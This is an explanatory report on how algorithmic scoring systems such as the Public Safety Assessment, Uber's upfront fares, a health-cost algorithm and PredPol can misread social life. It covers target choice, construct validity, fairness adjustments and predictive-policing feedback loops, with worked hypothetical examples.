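# How algorithmic systems misread social life, and what technical fixes can and cannot repair

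## How these systems turn social situations into scores and prices

An algorithmic decision system computes a number from recorded facts about people or situations, and that number is used in a decision. Courts use such systems to estimate whether a defendant will return for trial. Ride-hailing companies use them to set fares and drivers' pay and to assign trips. Employers, lenders, hospitals and welfare agencies use similar systems. Critics have long argued that these systems misread social life, because a correct calculation can still produce a wrong judgement about a person if it leaves out something that mattered. Better data or a better model can fix some of these failures but not others, and researchers disagree about which.

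### A defendant before a bail hearing

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a formula that scores how likely a person is to miss court or be arrested again before trial. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures built it from about 750,000 cases in roughly 300 American jurisdictions, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment* by APPR, the organisation that helps courts adopt the tool. Four states use it statewide, including New Jersey, where staff produced 54,633 assessments in 2024, according to the New Jersey Courts' report on the bail reform that began in 2017. New Jersey reformed bail because people were being held in jail when they could not pay it. On one day in October 2012, 12% of the people in the state's county jails were there because they could not pay $2,500 or less.

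Suppose police in New Jersey arrest a 22-year-old man for theft, and a judicial officer approves a warrant that sends him to jail until his first hearing. A judge must decide on his release within 48 hours, unless the prosecutor asks to detain him. In that time the court obtains his PSA, which uses nine factors: his age, whether the current charge is violent, whether he had another charge pending, any earlier misdemeanour, felony or violent convictions, any missed court dates in the past two years, any older ones, and any earlier sentence to jail or prison. According to APPR's *How the PSA Works*, four of these factors count towards a score for failure to appear, and seven towards a score for new arrest. Each factor carries a published number of points, and the total for each score is converted to a scale from 1 (lowest risk) to 6. A separate calculation determines whether he gets a flag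 for violent arrest.

Arizona Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) restricts staff to official records and forbids them to use anything the defendant tells them. A missed hearing counts even if he was in hospital or nobody can confirm that he received the summons. If he had two cases listed before the same judge at the same hour, his absence counts twice. Staff may pass his explanation to the judge, but the score doesn't change. The outcomes also have exact definitions. "Failure to appear" means that the defendant missed at least one hearing and the court responded with a warrant, a summons or something similar. "New criminal arrest" means an arrest for an offence that can carry jail or prison, whether or not the defendant committed it.

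Each jurisdiction writes its own rules for turning PSA scores into recommendations, which the PSA itself does not provide. New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework* (2024) sets out that state's rules in twelve steps. A 6 on either scale produces a preliminary "No Release Recommended". Lower scores lead to a grid of monitoring levels, from one phone call a month up to home detention or an electronic tag. The grid does not apply to murder charges, and for some minor charges the law rules out detention whatever the score. The judge decides after hearing both lawyers, often with details of the man's family, work and housing at hand. An estimate that is too high can put him in jail for days or under supervision for months, while one that is too low can result in harm to the victim of a new offence, or leave a court and witnesses waiting for someone who does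 not come.

### A driver offered a trip

Uber used to pay drivers by the minute and the mile. In much of its business, it now shows the driver a single computed sum for each trip. Uber's *More transparency with Upfront Fares* (2025) describes this sum as based on several factors beyond time and distance. Uber's *Upfront Fares, explained* groups the inputs into three categories: details of the trip, such as its estimated length and the two addresses; current demand, including traffic and how busy the destination is; and historic data on where and when demand and earnings are high. Some of these inputs are themselves predictions, such as how likely the driver is to get another job soon after the drop-off.

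The driver sees the sum offered, the pickup and the destination, and accepts or declines. The passenger's price is separate from that sum. Uber's *Upcoming changes to the driver app*, which announced a change in California, defined the company's fee as the passenger's price minus the driver's earnings. In Britain too, the driver's earnings and the passenger's price now move independently, an arrangement known as dynamic pay.

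Anyone can look up the PSA's points, but it is much harder to tell what Uber's driver-pay algorithm optimises. The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022) reports that when a journalist asked for every factor in driver pay, an Uber spokesman named several but did not answer questions about how the algorithm combines them. Uber says it aims to give drivers in the same area steadier earning opportunities. That may be true, but outsiders have no formula to check it against.

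*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.5 million trips from 258 British Uber drivers who had used data protection law to obtain their own records. Uber pays these drivers for the journey to the passenger and the trip itself, so they are not paid for the longer waits when demand is low. An employment tribunal, whose view the UK Supreme Court upheld in 2021, also counted the time a driver spends logged in and available as working time. Between 2020 and 2024 the drivers averaged £29.46 an hour on Uber's definition and £15.98 on the tribunal's, before fuel, insurance and upkeep of the car. The drivers volunteered and may have had more grievances than most, so these averages may not hold for all of the 100,000 or so Uber drivers in the country. The gap between the averages is more reliable, because it comes from dividing the same earnings by two counts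 of hours.

### From the world to new records

The same sequence of steps produces bail scores and trip prices. Something happens in the **world**, and part of it enters the **records**. A designer picks one recorded outcome to predict, the **target**, and fits a **model**, a rule that estimates the target from the other records. The model produces a **score** or a price, somebody uses it to make a **decision**, and the **consequence** of that decision leaves **new records**. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) draw a similar loop in the *Introduction* to their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, and warn that the word "measurement" makes the loop's first stage sound more neutral than it is.

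If the man in jail missed a hearing last year and the court issued a warrant, the system counts it as one "failure to appear". That count adds points to his score, which move him along the grid towards closer supervision. If he misses another hearing, a new warrant will add to his next score. For the driver, the system logs whether each offer was accepted or refused. Some of the drivers who worked with Binns and colleagues suspected that refusing offers led to fewer offers later, though the study did not establish this.

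Records can also change when behaviour has not. New Jersey passed laws in 2019 and 2021 that sped up expungement, the deletion of a case from court systems. The people whose low-level cases were deleted were generally at lower risk of rearrest, so removing them tends to raise the measured rearrest rate among those left in the data.

### The basic measures, on 100 people

In a hypothetical example, judges release 100 defendants before trial. A tool puts each defendant in one of three score bands, and police rearrest 30 of the 100 before their trials.

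| Score band | Predicted risk | People | Rearrested | Not rearrested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 40 | 4 | 36 |
| Middle | 30% | 40 | 12 | 28 |
| High | 70% | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| All | | 100 | 30 | 70 |

The target is rearrest, which is a proxy, meaning a recorded quantity that stands in for what people care about. Here, they care about whether someone commits a crime. The two can differ because police miss some offenders and arrest some innocent people. The base rate is the share of the whole group for whom the target occurs, which is 30% in this example.

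To act on the bands, a court needs a threshold, the score from which it treats a person as risky. If it flags only the high band, it flags 6 of the 70 people who stay free of arrest, a false positive rate of about 9%, and misses 16 of the 30 whom police rearrest, a false negative rate of 53%. If the court lowers the threshold to include the middle band, the false positive rate rises to 49% and the false negative rate falls to 13%, with the same people, data and model. How many people to flag wrongly in order to miss fewer rearrests is a policy question that statistics cannot settle.

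These rates are easy to misread because they have different denominators. With the high threshold, 30% of the people flagged (6 of 20) turn out to be harmless, but the false positive rate is 9%, because that rate is the same six people divided by all 70 harmless people. Much of the dispute over COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, is about which denominator matters.

Calibration is the match between predicted and actual risk. The imaginary tool is calibrated across all 100 people because 30% of those with a predicted risk of 30% are rearrested, and the other bands match too. Full calibration also requires a match within each group, such as men or women. Courts that use the PSA sometimes present its scores as success rates. A leaflet from Fresno County's *Public Safety Assessment* material gives a success rate of 89% for the lowest failure-to-appear score. The Arizona manual describes how to check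 whether people with a given score succeed at close to the predicted rate.

New Jersey's published results show that its pretrial risk tool ranks people in the right order, but not that its scores are calibrated. Among people released in 2023, 10.9% of those with the lowest score for new arrest faced a new charge before trial, compared with 66.2% of those with the highest. New Jersey Courts conclude that the tool works as intended. However, the report gives no predicted rates to compare with the actual ones, and the actual rate at the top score had been 58.2% two years earlier.

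### How context goes missing

"The model lacks context" can mean several things, and they call for different remedies.

The simplest gap is a missing column, where someone could record a fact but no field exists for it. The hospital stay is one example. The seriousness of the current charge is another, since neither of the PSA's two scales uses it. APPR's *Guide to the Release Condition Matrix* points out that a person with no criminal history who faces a first-degree violent charge will score very low. Many jurisdictions therefore add guidance beside the grid, such as New Jersey's list of charges that bypass it.

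A system can have all the input data it needs and still be trained to predict the wrong outcome. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, illustrate the difference between too little data and a biased target with two invented colleagues at a hospital. One trains a model to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses more of them in women. She adds records of women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. The other trains a model on human ratings of job candidates and finds that it marks women down. He adds many more women to the data, but nothing changes because the bias came from the ratings, and the new records contain the same kind of ratings. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan write in their textbook that a biased target is guaranteed to bias the predictions relative to what the designer meant to predict, whereas bias in another variable may or may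 not.

Some practices are not represented at all, and these are harder to spot because no blank cell marks them. Court appearance rates in New Jersey ran between 89% and 91% before the pandemic and passed 97% in 2020, when defendants could attend by phone or video. The courts offer remote hearings as only a partial explanation, and much else changed that year. But the four factors behind the failure-to-appear score all describe the defendant's past, not how the court holds its hearings. The factors also leave out the speed of trials. The pandemic left a backlog, and the average pretrial period for 2023 was still 337 days. The share of released people who faced a new charge for an indictable (serious) offence rose from under 14% before 2020 to about 20%, then fell back to 17.6% in 2023. The courts attribute part of the rise to the longer wait. Two defendants with identical answers on all nine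 factors can run different risks of rearrest simply because one spends more months awaiting trial.

### Broussard and technochauvinism

The idea that computers misunderstand the world reached many general readers through *Artificial Unintelligence* (2018), a book by Meredith Broussard, a former software developer who teaches data journalism at New York University. Her website defines her term "technochauvinism" as the belief that technology is always the solution. In the Los Angeles Times interview *Talking with Meredith Broussard about 'Artificial Unintelligence'*, she said that a board book suits a small child better than a computer does, because the child cannot yet use a mouse and the book never runs out of power. Her main example in the interview was One Laptop per Child, a project to equip schoolchildren with computers. Its planners provided a hand crank to make up for the lack of electricity,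 but did too little to provide lesson plans in local languages, teacher training or repairs. Broussard supports computers in schools as an addition to what is already there.

The book makes two separate claims, the first of which is about what computers can do. Aggarwal (2019), in *Book Review*, summarises it with the example of a Google translation that described an out-of-order bathroom as "dead", because the program matched patterns without understanding meaning. Broussard doubted for the same reason that computers could cope with driving. This claim has held up poorly, since current systems routinely handle such phrases and driverless taxis carry paying passengers.

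The other claim, about records, does not depend on how capable the software is. Heath (2021), in *Meredith Broussard, Artificial Unintelligence*, recounts Broussard's inquiry into why pupils in poor school districts failed standardised tests. Some districts owned the textbooks the tests drew on but had no up-to-date record of them, so new books sat unopened in closets. No analysis of those records would have found the books. Likewise, a model far more capable than the PSA's table of points would still treat the hospital stay as a failure to appear if it were restricted to the same nine factors.

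Aggarwal finds the book's tone moralistic at times and thinks it blames Silicon Valley for too much. Technochauvinism is also limited as a diagnosis because it describes an attitude in the people who build or buy a system, and a designer with that attitude can still produce something that works. Identifying that attitude does not show which failures more engineering would fix.

### Engineering problems and framing problems

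A failure is an engineering problem if changing only the data, the model or the threshold fixes it, and a framing problem if it lasts until someone changes the target, the decision or the institution. The heart-attack model had an engineering problem, while the hiring model had a framing problem because no amount of extra data helped as long as human ratings remained the target. Andrew Selbst and colleagues go further and describe five traps that designers fall into when they leave out social context. The two-way test is cruder, but it requires a definite answer about a specific case.

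Uber drivers' waiting time goes unpaid because of how the company defines work, not because the data is missing. Binns and colleagues calculated the waiting time from Uber's own records. This makes it a framing problem, though engineering could ease it. Drivers in the study wanted Uber to advise them on which hours to work, and good forecasts might well shorten the wait, but the remaining time would still be unpaid.

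Some fixes fall into more than one category. When a summons may never have arrived, adding a field for confirmed receipt repairs the data, but it also gives the court a new duty, because somebody has to confirm delivery. The court must then decide whether an absence without confirmed notice should count as a failure to appear. If it decides not to count such absences, it also changes the target.

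## Choosing what to predict

When a court decides whether an absence without confirmed notice counts as a failure to appear, it is choosing a target, the outcome a system will predict. Someone makes this kind of choice for every predictive system, usually before there is a model to test. A lender wants to know who is creditworthy and a court wants to know who is dangerous, but no database records either quality directly. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) treats the choice of target as a separate step in building a system, and gives the example of a lender that predicts the probability of a missed loan payment in place of "creditworthiness".

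### How an aim becomes a target

Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, studied one such choice at a large American e-commerce company, where one of them worked as a data scientist for six months in 2017. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, collects the details of people with poor credit who want to finance a car and sells these "leads" to dealers. A manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep paying for them.

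Staff disagreed about what lead quality meant. Some thought it depended on the person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They settled on whether the dealer could finance the purchase. Dealers differed in whom they approved, so the task became matching each person to the dealer most likely to approve them. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved. The team turned to credit scores, which it had for only about 10% of leads, and only as ranges that overlapped between suppliers. Market research suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of getting financing, so the task became predicting whether a person's score was above or below 500. For people near 500, the models did barely better than chance, and the company eventually halted the project.

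Each substitution made sense given the available data, and nobody on the team discussed its ethics. Yet the two versions would have treated people differently. Matching gives almost everyone a chance with some dealer, but it repeats the dealers' past preferences, including any prejudices. The 500 cutoff might send dealers people they would otherwise have ignored, but it drops everyone below it, even if dealers had financed such people before. Passi and Barocas don't think either version is plainly fairer. They describe only one failed project in detail, though they saw similar negotiations in other projects at the company.

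They also describe a problem that matters more for courts. Developers usually test a model on data labelled the same way as its training data. If the labels are wrong in both, the test measures how well the model predicts the label but doesn't reveal the label's errors.

### Construct validity

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) takes the methods social scientists have long used to measure things they cannot observe and applies them to algorithmic systems. A construct is an unobservable quantity, such as a teacher's effectiveness or a person's risk of reoffending. Researchers infer it from things they can observe, using assumptions that connect the two. Construct validity is the degree to which the resulting numbers are a meaningful and useful measure of the construct. Because validity is a matter of degree, people have to argue for it with several kinds of evidence.

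Validity differs from reliability, which is whether measuring an unchanged thing twice gives similar results. A reliable measure can still measure the wrong thing. Jacobs and Wallach cite a formula based on pupils' test scores that was probably unreliable, because it rated an experienced New York teacher 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next.

Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of construct validity. One is face validity, which is whether the numbers look plausible, as COMPAS scores probably do. The tool does less well on content validity, which is whether a measure captures the whole construct and nothing else. COMPAS defines reoffending as a new misdemeanour or felony arrest within two years, but arrests do not match crimes. Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same construct, which is reassuring only if those measures are sound. COMPAS scores would probably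 match those of other tools that predict arrests, because they share the same flaw. Discriminant validity is whether a measure avoids capturing other things, such as how heavily police patrol a neighbourhood. Predictive validity is whether a measure predicts related outcomes that were not used to build it.

Developers rarely run such checks on targets. In 2023, *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* still listed protocols for assessing a target's validity as future work. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk tools in courts, finds that validation studies often give too little attention to how the recorded outcomes come about.

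### Rearrest

An offence leads to a rearrest only if somebody notices it, the police identify a suspect, and an officer decides to make an arrest. A model trained on rearrest therefore predicts a mixture of what people do and what the police do.

Suppose that 20% of people released from jail reoffend in each of two areas. Police detect half of the offences in the first area and a quarter in the second. For simplicity, assume that nobody reoffends more than once and police never arrest the wrong person.

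| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| People released | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who reoffend | 200 | 200 |
| Share of offences detected | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| People rearrested | 100 | 50 |
| Recorded rate | 10% | 5% |

A model that predicted the rearrest record perfectly would rate people in area A as twice as risky as people in area B, although both groups are equally likely to offend. It would also pass every test run on that record. It would be calibrated in both areas, because its predictions of 10% and 5% would match the rates at which police rearrest people there. The tests would count 100 undetected offenders in area A and 150 in area B as people who stayed out of trouble. Testing the model on people released next year would give the same result, and more data would only make it more precise about rearrest rates rather than offending rates.

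Published accuracy figures also show only how well a tool ranks people by recorded outcomes, not by what they did. A common measure is the AUC, the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a random person with the outcome than to a random person without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the PSA, that found values from 0.64 to 0.73, so these tools rank people moderately well by recorded outcomes.

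If detection rates were known, the recorded rates would be easy to correct. Dividing 10% by a half and 5% by a quarter gives 20% in both areas. But the court's records do not contain detection rates, and a real difference in reoffending could produce the same records. Suppose police detect half of the offences in both areas, while 20% of people reoffend in area A and only 10% in area B. The recorded rates are again 10% and 5%, but now the doubled risk is correct. Distinguishing these two cases requires evidence from outside the record, such as surveys that ask people about offences they have suffered or committed.

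Extra information can even make predictions of offending worse. Michael Zanger-Tishler, Julian Nyarko and Sharad Goel (2024) compare people with similar arrest histories in heavily and lightly policed areas. In the table above, each recorded offence stands for two committed offences in the heavily policed area A and four in the lightly policed area B. If two people have the same number of past arrests, the one from area B has probably offended more. A model that includes the neighbourhood will predict arrests better, but it will wrongly rank the person from area A as the more likely offender. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend leaving the neighbourhood out in such a case. Detection rates can also shift over time, for instance when earlier records determine where police patrol.

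Rearrest also lumps together offences of very different seriousness. If the target is "any new arrest", someone who is unlikely to hurt anyone may still get a high risk score because they are likely to be caught with drugs. Developers could predict only arrests for violent offences, but these are much rarer, so there are fewer cases to learn from. Predicting convictions would exclude some mistaken arrests, but convictions also depend on the decisions of prosecutors and courts, and they still miss every offence that the police did not detect.

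### Failure to appear

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe failure to appear, along with subsequent offending, as a clear benchmark compared with questions such as whether a legal opinion was correct. In that sense they are right, because a court knows who was absent. Detection is much less of a problem than it is with crime. But the same label covers people who fled the state, people whose bus did not come and people who forgot the date.

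In an invented example, 150 of 1,000 released defendants miss a hearing, 10 because they have fled and 140 through some mishap. A model that identified all 140 people who had mishaps and none of the 10 who fled would catch 93% of failures to appear. It would be excellent by the usual standards but useless for finding people who intend to escape justice. If most absences come from disorganised lives or poor transport, a model will mainly learn the signs of those.

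Predicting any missed hearing is reasonable if the court wants to keep hearings running on time, because a missed hearing wastes as much time when the person forgot as when they fled. The reasons matter if the court is deciding whom to jail, because a text message may help someone who forgets but will not stop someone determined to leave. A court could record the two cases separately, for example by noting whether the person came back voluntarily within a few days. Clerks would have to collect that information for some years before anyone could train a model on it.

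### Cost in place of illness

The best-documented case of a badly chosen target comes from health care. American health systems use commercial algorithms to select patients with complex needs for programmes that provide extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed that one widely used algorithm predicted how much patients would cost rather than how ill they would be. Sicker people generally cost more, but at the same level of illness, less money was spent on Black patients, who had less access to care.

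Obermeyer and colleagues had access to the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health, which outsiders seldom get. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the white patients' average of 3.8. The researchers then simulated replacing healthier white patients above that threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

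A check on costs would not have revealed the problem, partly because Black patients in the sample cost more per year on average than white patients ($8,442 against $7,540). These costs gave no obvious reason to expect the algorithm to rank Black patients lower. But Black patients were much sicker, with an average of 1.9 active chronic illnesses against 1.2, and they had more emergency visits and fewer ordinary outpatient visits.

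*How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, from the business school Chicago Booth, reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined costs with the number of active chronic conditions, which removed most of the bias. According to *Research Insights* from NIHCM, a health-care research foundation, the team compared alternative targets by how much each reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients relative to white patients with the same score. This measure somewhat favours the new target, because both include chronic conditions. The count of chronic conditions also depends on diagnoses, and patients who rarely see a doctor receive fewer of them. The tests used existing data, so they do not show whether patients became healthier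 after a hospital switched to the new target.

Later in 2019 Jacobs and Wallach used the case to argue that validity checks could catch such harms early. The low number of Black patients selected was alone reason for suspicion, given how much worse their health was on average, and comparing the scores with patients' actual health showed that the two did not match. The improved target is still a proxy. The programme is meant for the patients who would benefit most, and the hospital assumes that they are the ones with the greatest needs, but some very ill patients may gain little from extra appointments.

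By this report's definitions, the hospital had a framing problem, because more data or a better model would only have predicted cost more accurately. Yet the fix was much like an engineering fix, since the programme, its purpose and its staff stayed the same and the team could build the new target from existing data. A framing problem can therefore be easy to fix when a better record is available and nobody important objects to using it. Criminal courts would find it harder to replace rearrest as a target, because there is no record of undetected crimes.

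### Is the cost of fairness overstated?

Critics of fairness adjustments argue that making a risk tool treat groups more equally makes it less accurate, so that courts release more people who go on to commit crimes. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) respond that these critics measure accuracy against the wrong outcome. Courts want to know whether someone will commit a crime, especially a violent one, but the risk tool COMPAS predicts rearrest, and police arrest Black people more often than their offending would justify. An adjustment that moves scores away from the arrest record may therefore bring them closer to actual offending. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai accept that an adjustment could correct too much or too little, but they claim that it does not reduce safety as long as it corrects for no more than the bias in the arrests.

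The two imaginary areas show when this works. A model that gave both areas a risk of 7.5% would predict recorded arrests less accurately. Treating the areas alike would be right if people in both offend at the same rate, but if people in area B offend half as often as those in area A, it would also make the model worse at predicting crime. The arrest records are identical in both cases, so the argument depends on outside evidence about the size of the bias. That evidence is fairly good for drugs. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite estimates that Black people make up 29% of drug arrests but about 12.5% of illegal drug users. For crime in general, they say there is no reliable data on who commits it. This is a fair objection to treating arrests as crimes, but it also means they can't say how large a correction should be.

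Their experiments add less than they seem to. They report that, with criminal history held constant, Black people receive COMPAS scores 12% to 19% higher than otherwise similar people. But the variables they list, which include age, sex, marital status and legal status, don't include a count of earlier arrests or convictions, so some of the gap may reflect differences in criminal history, which COMPAS takes into account.

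They also report that an ordinary model widens the racial disparity in its training data by about 20%. Their dataset does not record reoffending, so they trained the model to reproduce COMPAS's scores, divided into high and low. The result therefore does not show what happens when a model learns from arrests. We should also expect some widening whenever a model has to answer yes or no. If 60% of one group and 40% of another are rated high, and group membership is the model's only input, the model is most accurate when it rates everyone in the first group high and nobody in the second.

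The article tests fairness adjustments using follow-up data on rearrest. It uses "false positive" in two opposite senses. The counts below follow the sense in its conclusion, which also gives plausible rearrest rates. Police rearrested 441 of the 1,244 people in the test group.

| Model | Rearrested people rated high risk (of 441) | Other people rated high risk (of 803) |
|---|---|---|
| First test, ordinary model | 210 | 90 |
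| First test, adjusted for equal shares rated low risk | 20 | 3 |
| Second test, ordinary model | 290 | 141 |
| Second test, adjusted for similar error rates | 180 | 39 |

In the first test, the adjusted model achieved equality by rating about 98% of both groups low risk. If the counts are read the opposite way, it rated about 98% of them high risk. Under either reading, the model had almost stopped distinguishing between people, which does not correct for biased arrests.

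The second test is more favourable to Cofone and Khern-am-nuai. Correct predictions fell only from 952 to 944, so accuracy hardly fell even by the critics' own measure. Among people who were not rearrested, the share wrongly rated high risk fell from 27% to 7.5% for Black people and from 10% to 2.7% for everyone else. But the adjusted model also rated far fewer people high risk, 219 instead of the ordinary model's 431. Raising the threshold would have a similar effect. The adjusted model missed another 110 people who were later rearrested, which barely shows in the total of correct predictions because it also spared 102 others a wrong rating.

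Both tests measure errors against rearrest, so neither can show that the adjusted model was better at predicting crime. The article's main claim may be true, but its data cannot confirm it. Its criticism of the usual estimates still holds, because a loss of accuracy in predicting arrests is not the same as a number of additional crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's most practical suggestion is to stop using drug arrests to predict reoffending at all. Independent surveys of drug use make the case for this stronger than the case for a general correction, and a developer could do it by leaving those arrests out of the outcome the model predicts.

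## When predictions change the records they learn from

Leaving drug arrests out of a target removes one way police activity distorts the data. Place-based predictive policing raises a further difficulty because police patrol where it forecasts crime, and what they find goes into the data used for the next forecast.

### From a crime record to a patrol and back

The best-known product of this kind was PredPol. It divided a city into squares of about 500 by 500 feet and used only the type, place and time of past crimes. Its formula for the crime rate in a square at time t was

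λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the square's baseline. Each earlier crime there, at time tᵢ, adds an amount that starts at θω and fades at a rate that depends on ω. The formula comes from research on earthquakes, where one shock makes aftershocks more likely.

Suppose an officer finds drugs on somebody in one square. The arrest raises that square's predicted rate, so the square appears on the next day's patrol map and officers get another chance to find drugs there. Somebody who carries the same drugs through a square without patrols leaves no record. Earthquake data don't have this problem because there are seismographs everywhere, as *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) points out.

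Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, simulated the effect in Oakland, California. From a national health survey, they estimated that drug users were spread fairly evenly across the city. Police records showed about 200 times more drug arrests in two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods than elsewhere. Lum later explained, in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, that these "arrests" were a version of the police department's crime reports. Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the records for every day of 2011. It would have sent patrols to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about equal.

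So far, the algorithm had only reproduced a pattern already in the records. To add feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would record 20% more crime in the squares they were told to patrol. They fed the extra crimes back into the algorithm, and its predictions increasingly concentrated crime in those squares. The simulation shows what would happen if patrols found that much more crime, not that they do. The company told Mic, for *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that it did not predict drug crimes because police can enforce drug laws selectively. That answers the Oakland example well, but the same loop could occur with any offence that police mostly discover themselves.

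### An urn with two neighbourhoods

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) reduced the problem to one officer and two areas. An urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, coloured by area. Every morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and goes to the matching area. The officer adds another ball of that colour only if they find a crime there.

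If p is an area's share of the balls and λ is the chance that a visit there uncovers a crime, then the chance of a new ball for area A on a given day is p(A) × λ(A), and likewise for B. New records therefore depend on crime multiplied by patrols, and patrols depend on the crime recorded earlier.

Suppose a visit uncovers a crime 10% of the time in A and 20% in B, and the urn starts with 10 balls of each colour. Ensign and colleagues want each area to receive patrols in proportion to its crime, so B should get two-thirds of the patrols. The table shows what happens on average.

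| Day | Records from A | Records from B | Patrols sent to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 250 | 20 | 40 | 67% |
| 1,050 | 40 | 160 | 80% |
| 4,800 | 90 | 810 | 90% |

At first B gains two records for every one in A, which is the true ratio. Once B receives two-thirds of the patrols, it gains four for every one, and at 80% it gains eight. B's share of the urn passes the correct level around day 250 and keeps rising.

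Ensign and colleagues prove that the area with more crime eventually gets all the patrols, however small the difference, and give rates of 10% and 11% as an example. But by the arithmetic behind the table, an urn with those rates would take about 37 years to send 60% of patrols to the busier area, and nearly nine billion years to send 90%. Over any realistic period, luck in the first few months would matter more than the difference in crime.

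The feedback loop is faster when old records expire, as they did in PredPol, which learned from the previous 180 days. Ensign and colleagues also used Oakland data for two neighbourhoods to simulate an urn model that lost about 1% of its balls each day. Over 1,000 days, the model moved towards sending every patrol to the neighbourhood with more drug use, although that neighbourhood's correct share was 56.7%.

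The problem remains even when both areas have the same crime rate. Each area's long-run share of patrols is then random, with an average equal to its starting share of recorded crimes. If the records begin with 60 crimes in A and 40 in B, A will on average keep 60% of the patrols, and more data from the urn will not show that the crime rates are equal.

### Correcting for where police went

The proposed correction is for the officer to draw a second ball after finding a crime, and to record the crime only if that ball has the other colour. If B receives 90% of patrols, the urn gains a ball for 10% of the crimes found in B and 90% of those found in A. The chance of a new ball is then p(A) × λ(A) × p(B) for area A and p(B) × λ(B) × p(A) for area B. Both contain p(A) × p(B), so the records grow in the ratio of λ(A) to λ(B), the true ratio of crime. Survey statisticians do something similar when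 they give less weight to people they were more likely to sample. When Ensign and colleagues filtered PredPol's inputs this way in a simulation, its predictions fluctuated widely around the correct ratio.

The correction should apply only to crimes that patrols discovered, so it requires knowing who reported each crime and how likely police were to be in each area. Both facts are often missing. For *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023), The Markup requested patrol data from 38 jurisdictions that had used PredPol. Only Plainfield, New Jersey, supplied enough to analyse, and its crime reports did not show whether an officer or a member of the public had reported the incident. The correction also cannot work in areas with no patrols, because there are no discoveries to reweight.

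A harder problem is that the correction accounts for unequal numbers of patrols but assumes officers find crime in proportion to how much there is. If they search people more readily in A, each visit there produces more arrests, and the corrected urn settles on the wrong ratio. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might not work in that case.

### When victims supply the records

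Most crimes enter police records because victims or witnesses report them. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) puts the share reported this way at around 80%, and the share reported by police on the scene at about 6%. Someone whose car is stolen will usually call the police whether or not a patrol was nearby.

Ensign and colleagues show that such reports weaken the loop without removing it. In the example above, B's correct share of patrols is 67%. Under their equation, B receives 100% in the long run if there are no reports, and 73% if reports and discoveries have equal weight. If patrols supply only about 6% of the records, the error falls below one percentage point. These figures assume that residents report crime at its true rate, but the loop should still be much weaker for burglary and car theft than for drug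 possession. Patrols may also deter crime, which would lower the count in the squares they visit.

Crime reports from the public are also biased, though the direction of the bias is not obvious. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) cites research finding that people who see the police as just and legitimate are more willing to report crime. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) cites American government figures in which Black, Latino and lower-income victims were more likely to report a crime than white and better-off victims. It also cites a study of New York neighbourhoods where more police use of force led to fewer calls to the city's non-emergency line. If police use of force also discourages people from reporting crime, heavy policing could make an area look safer in the records than it is.

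### Performative prediction

Policing is one example of performative prediction, in which acting on a prediction changes the outcome it is meant to predict. The term comes from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020). *Performative Prediction* gives the example of a bank that charges higher interest to borrowers it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default.

θ stands for a model's settings, and D(θ) for the data that result when people act on that model. Ordinary machine learning treats the data as fixed, but here each retraining chooses the settings with the lowest error on data that the previous model helped to produce. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on D(θ) produces the same θ.

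Suppose, in an adaptation of the paper's coin-toss example, that 60% of a group of borrowers would default if the bank predicted a 50% risk and charged them accordingly. Each percentage point the bank adds to that prediction raises the default rate by a fifth of a point. If the bank predicts 60%, 62% will default. If it then predicts 62%, 62.4% will default, and after more retraining the prediction and the default rate both settle at 62.5%. The model is now stable, and its predictions are correct when the bank uses them to set what it charges.

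But stability does not mean that 62.5% of these people would have defaulted anyway, or that the model has the lowest possible error. In this example, the average squared error would be slightly lower if the bank predicted 66.7%, because defaults would then rise to 63.3% and outcomes further from 50% are easier to predict. The model with the lowest error is therefore worse for the borrowers and wrong about their default rate. A stable prediction can also be unfair. In an urn model without reports from residents, sending every patrol to B is stable because all new records then come from B.

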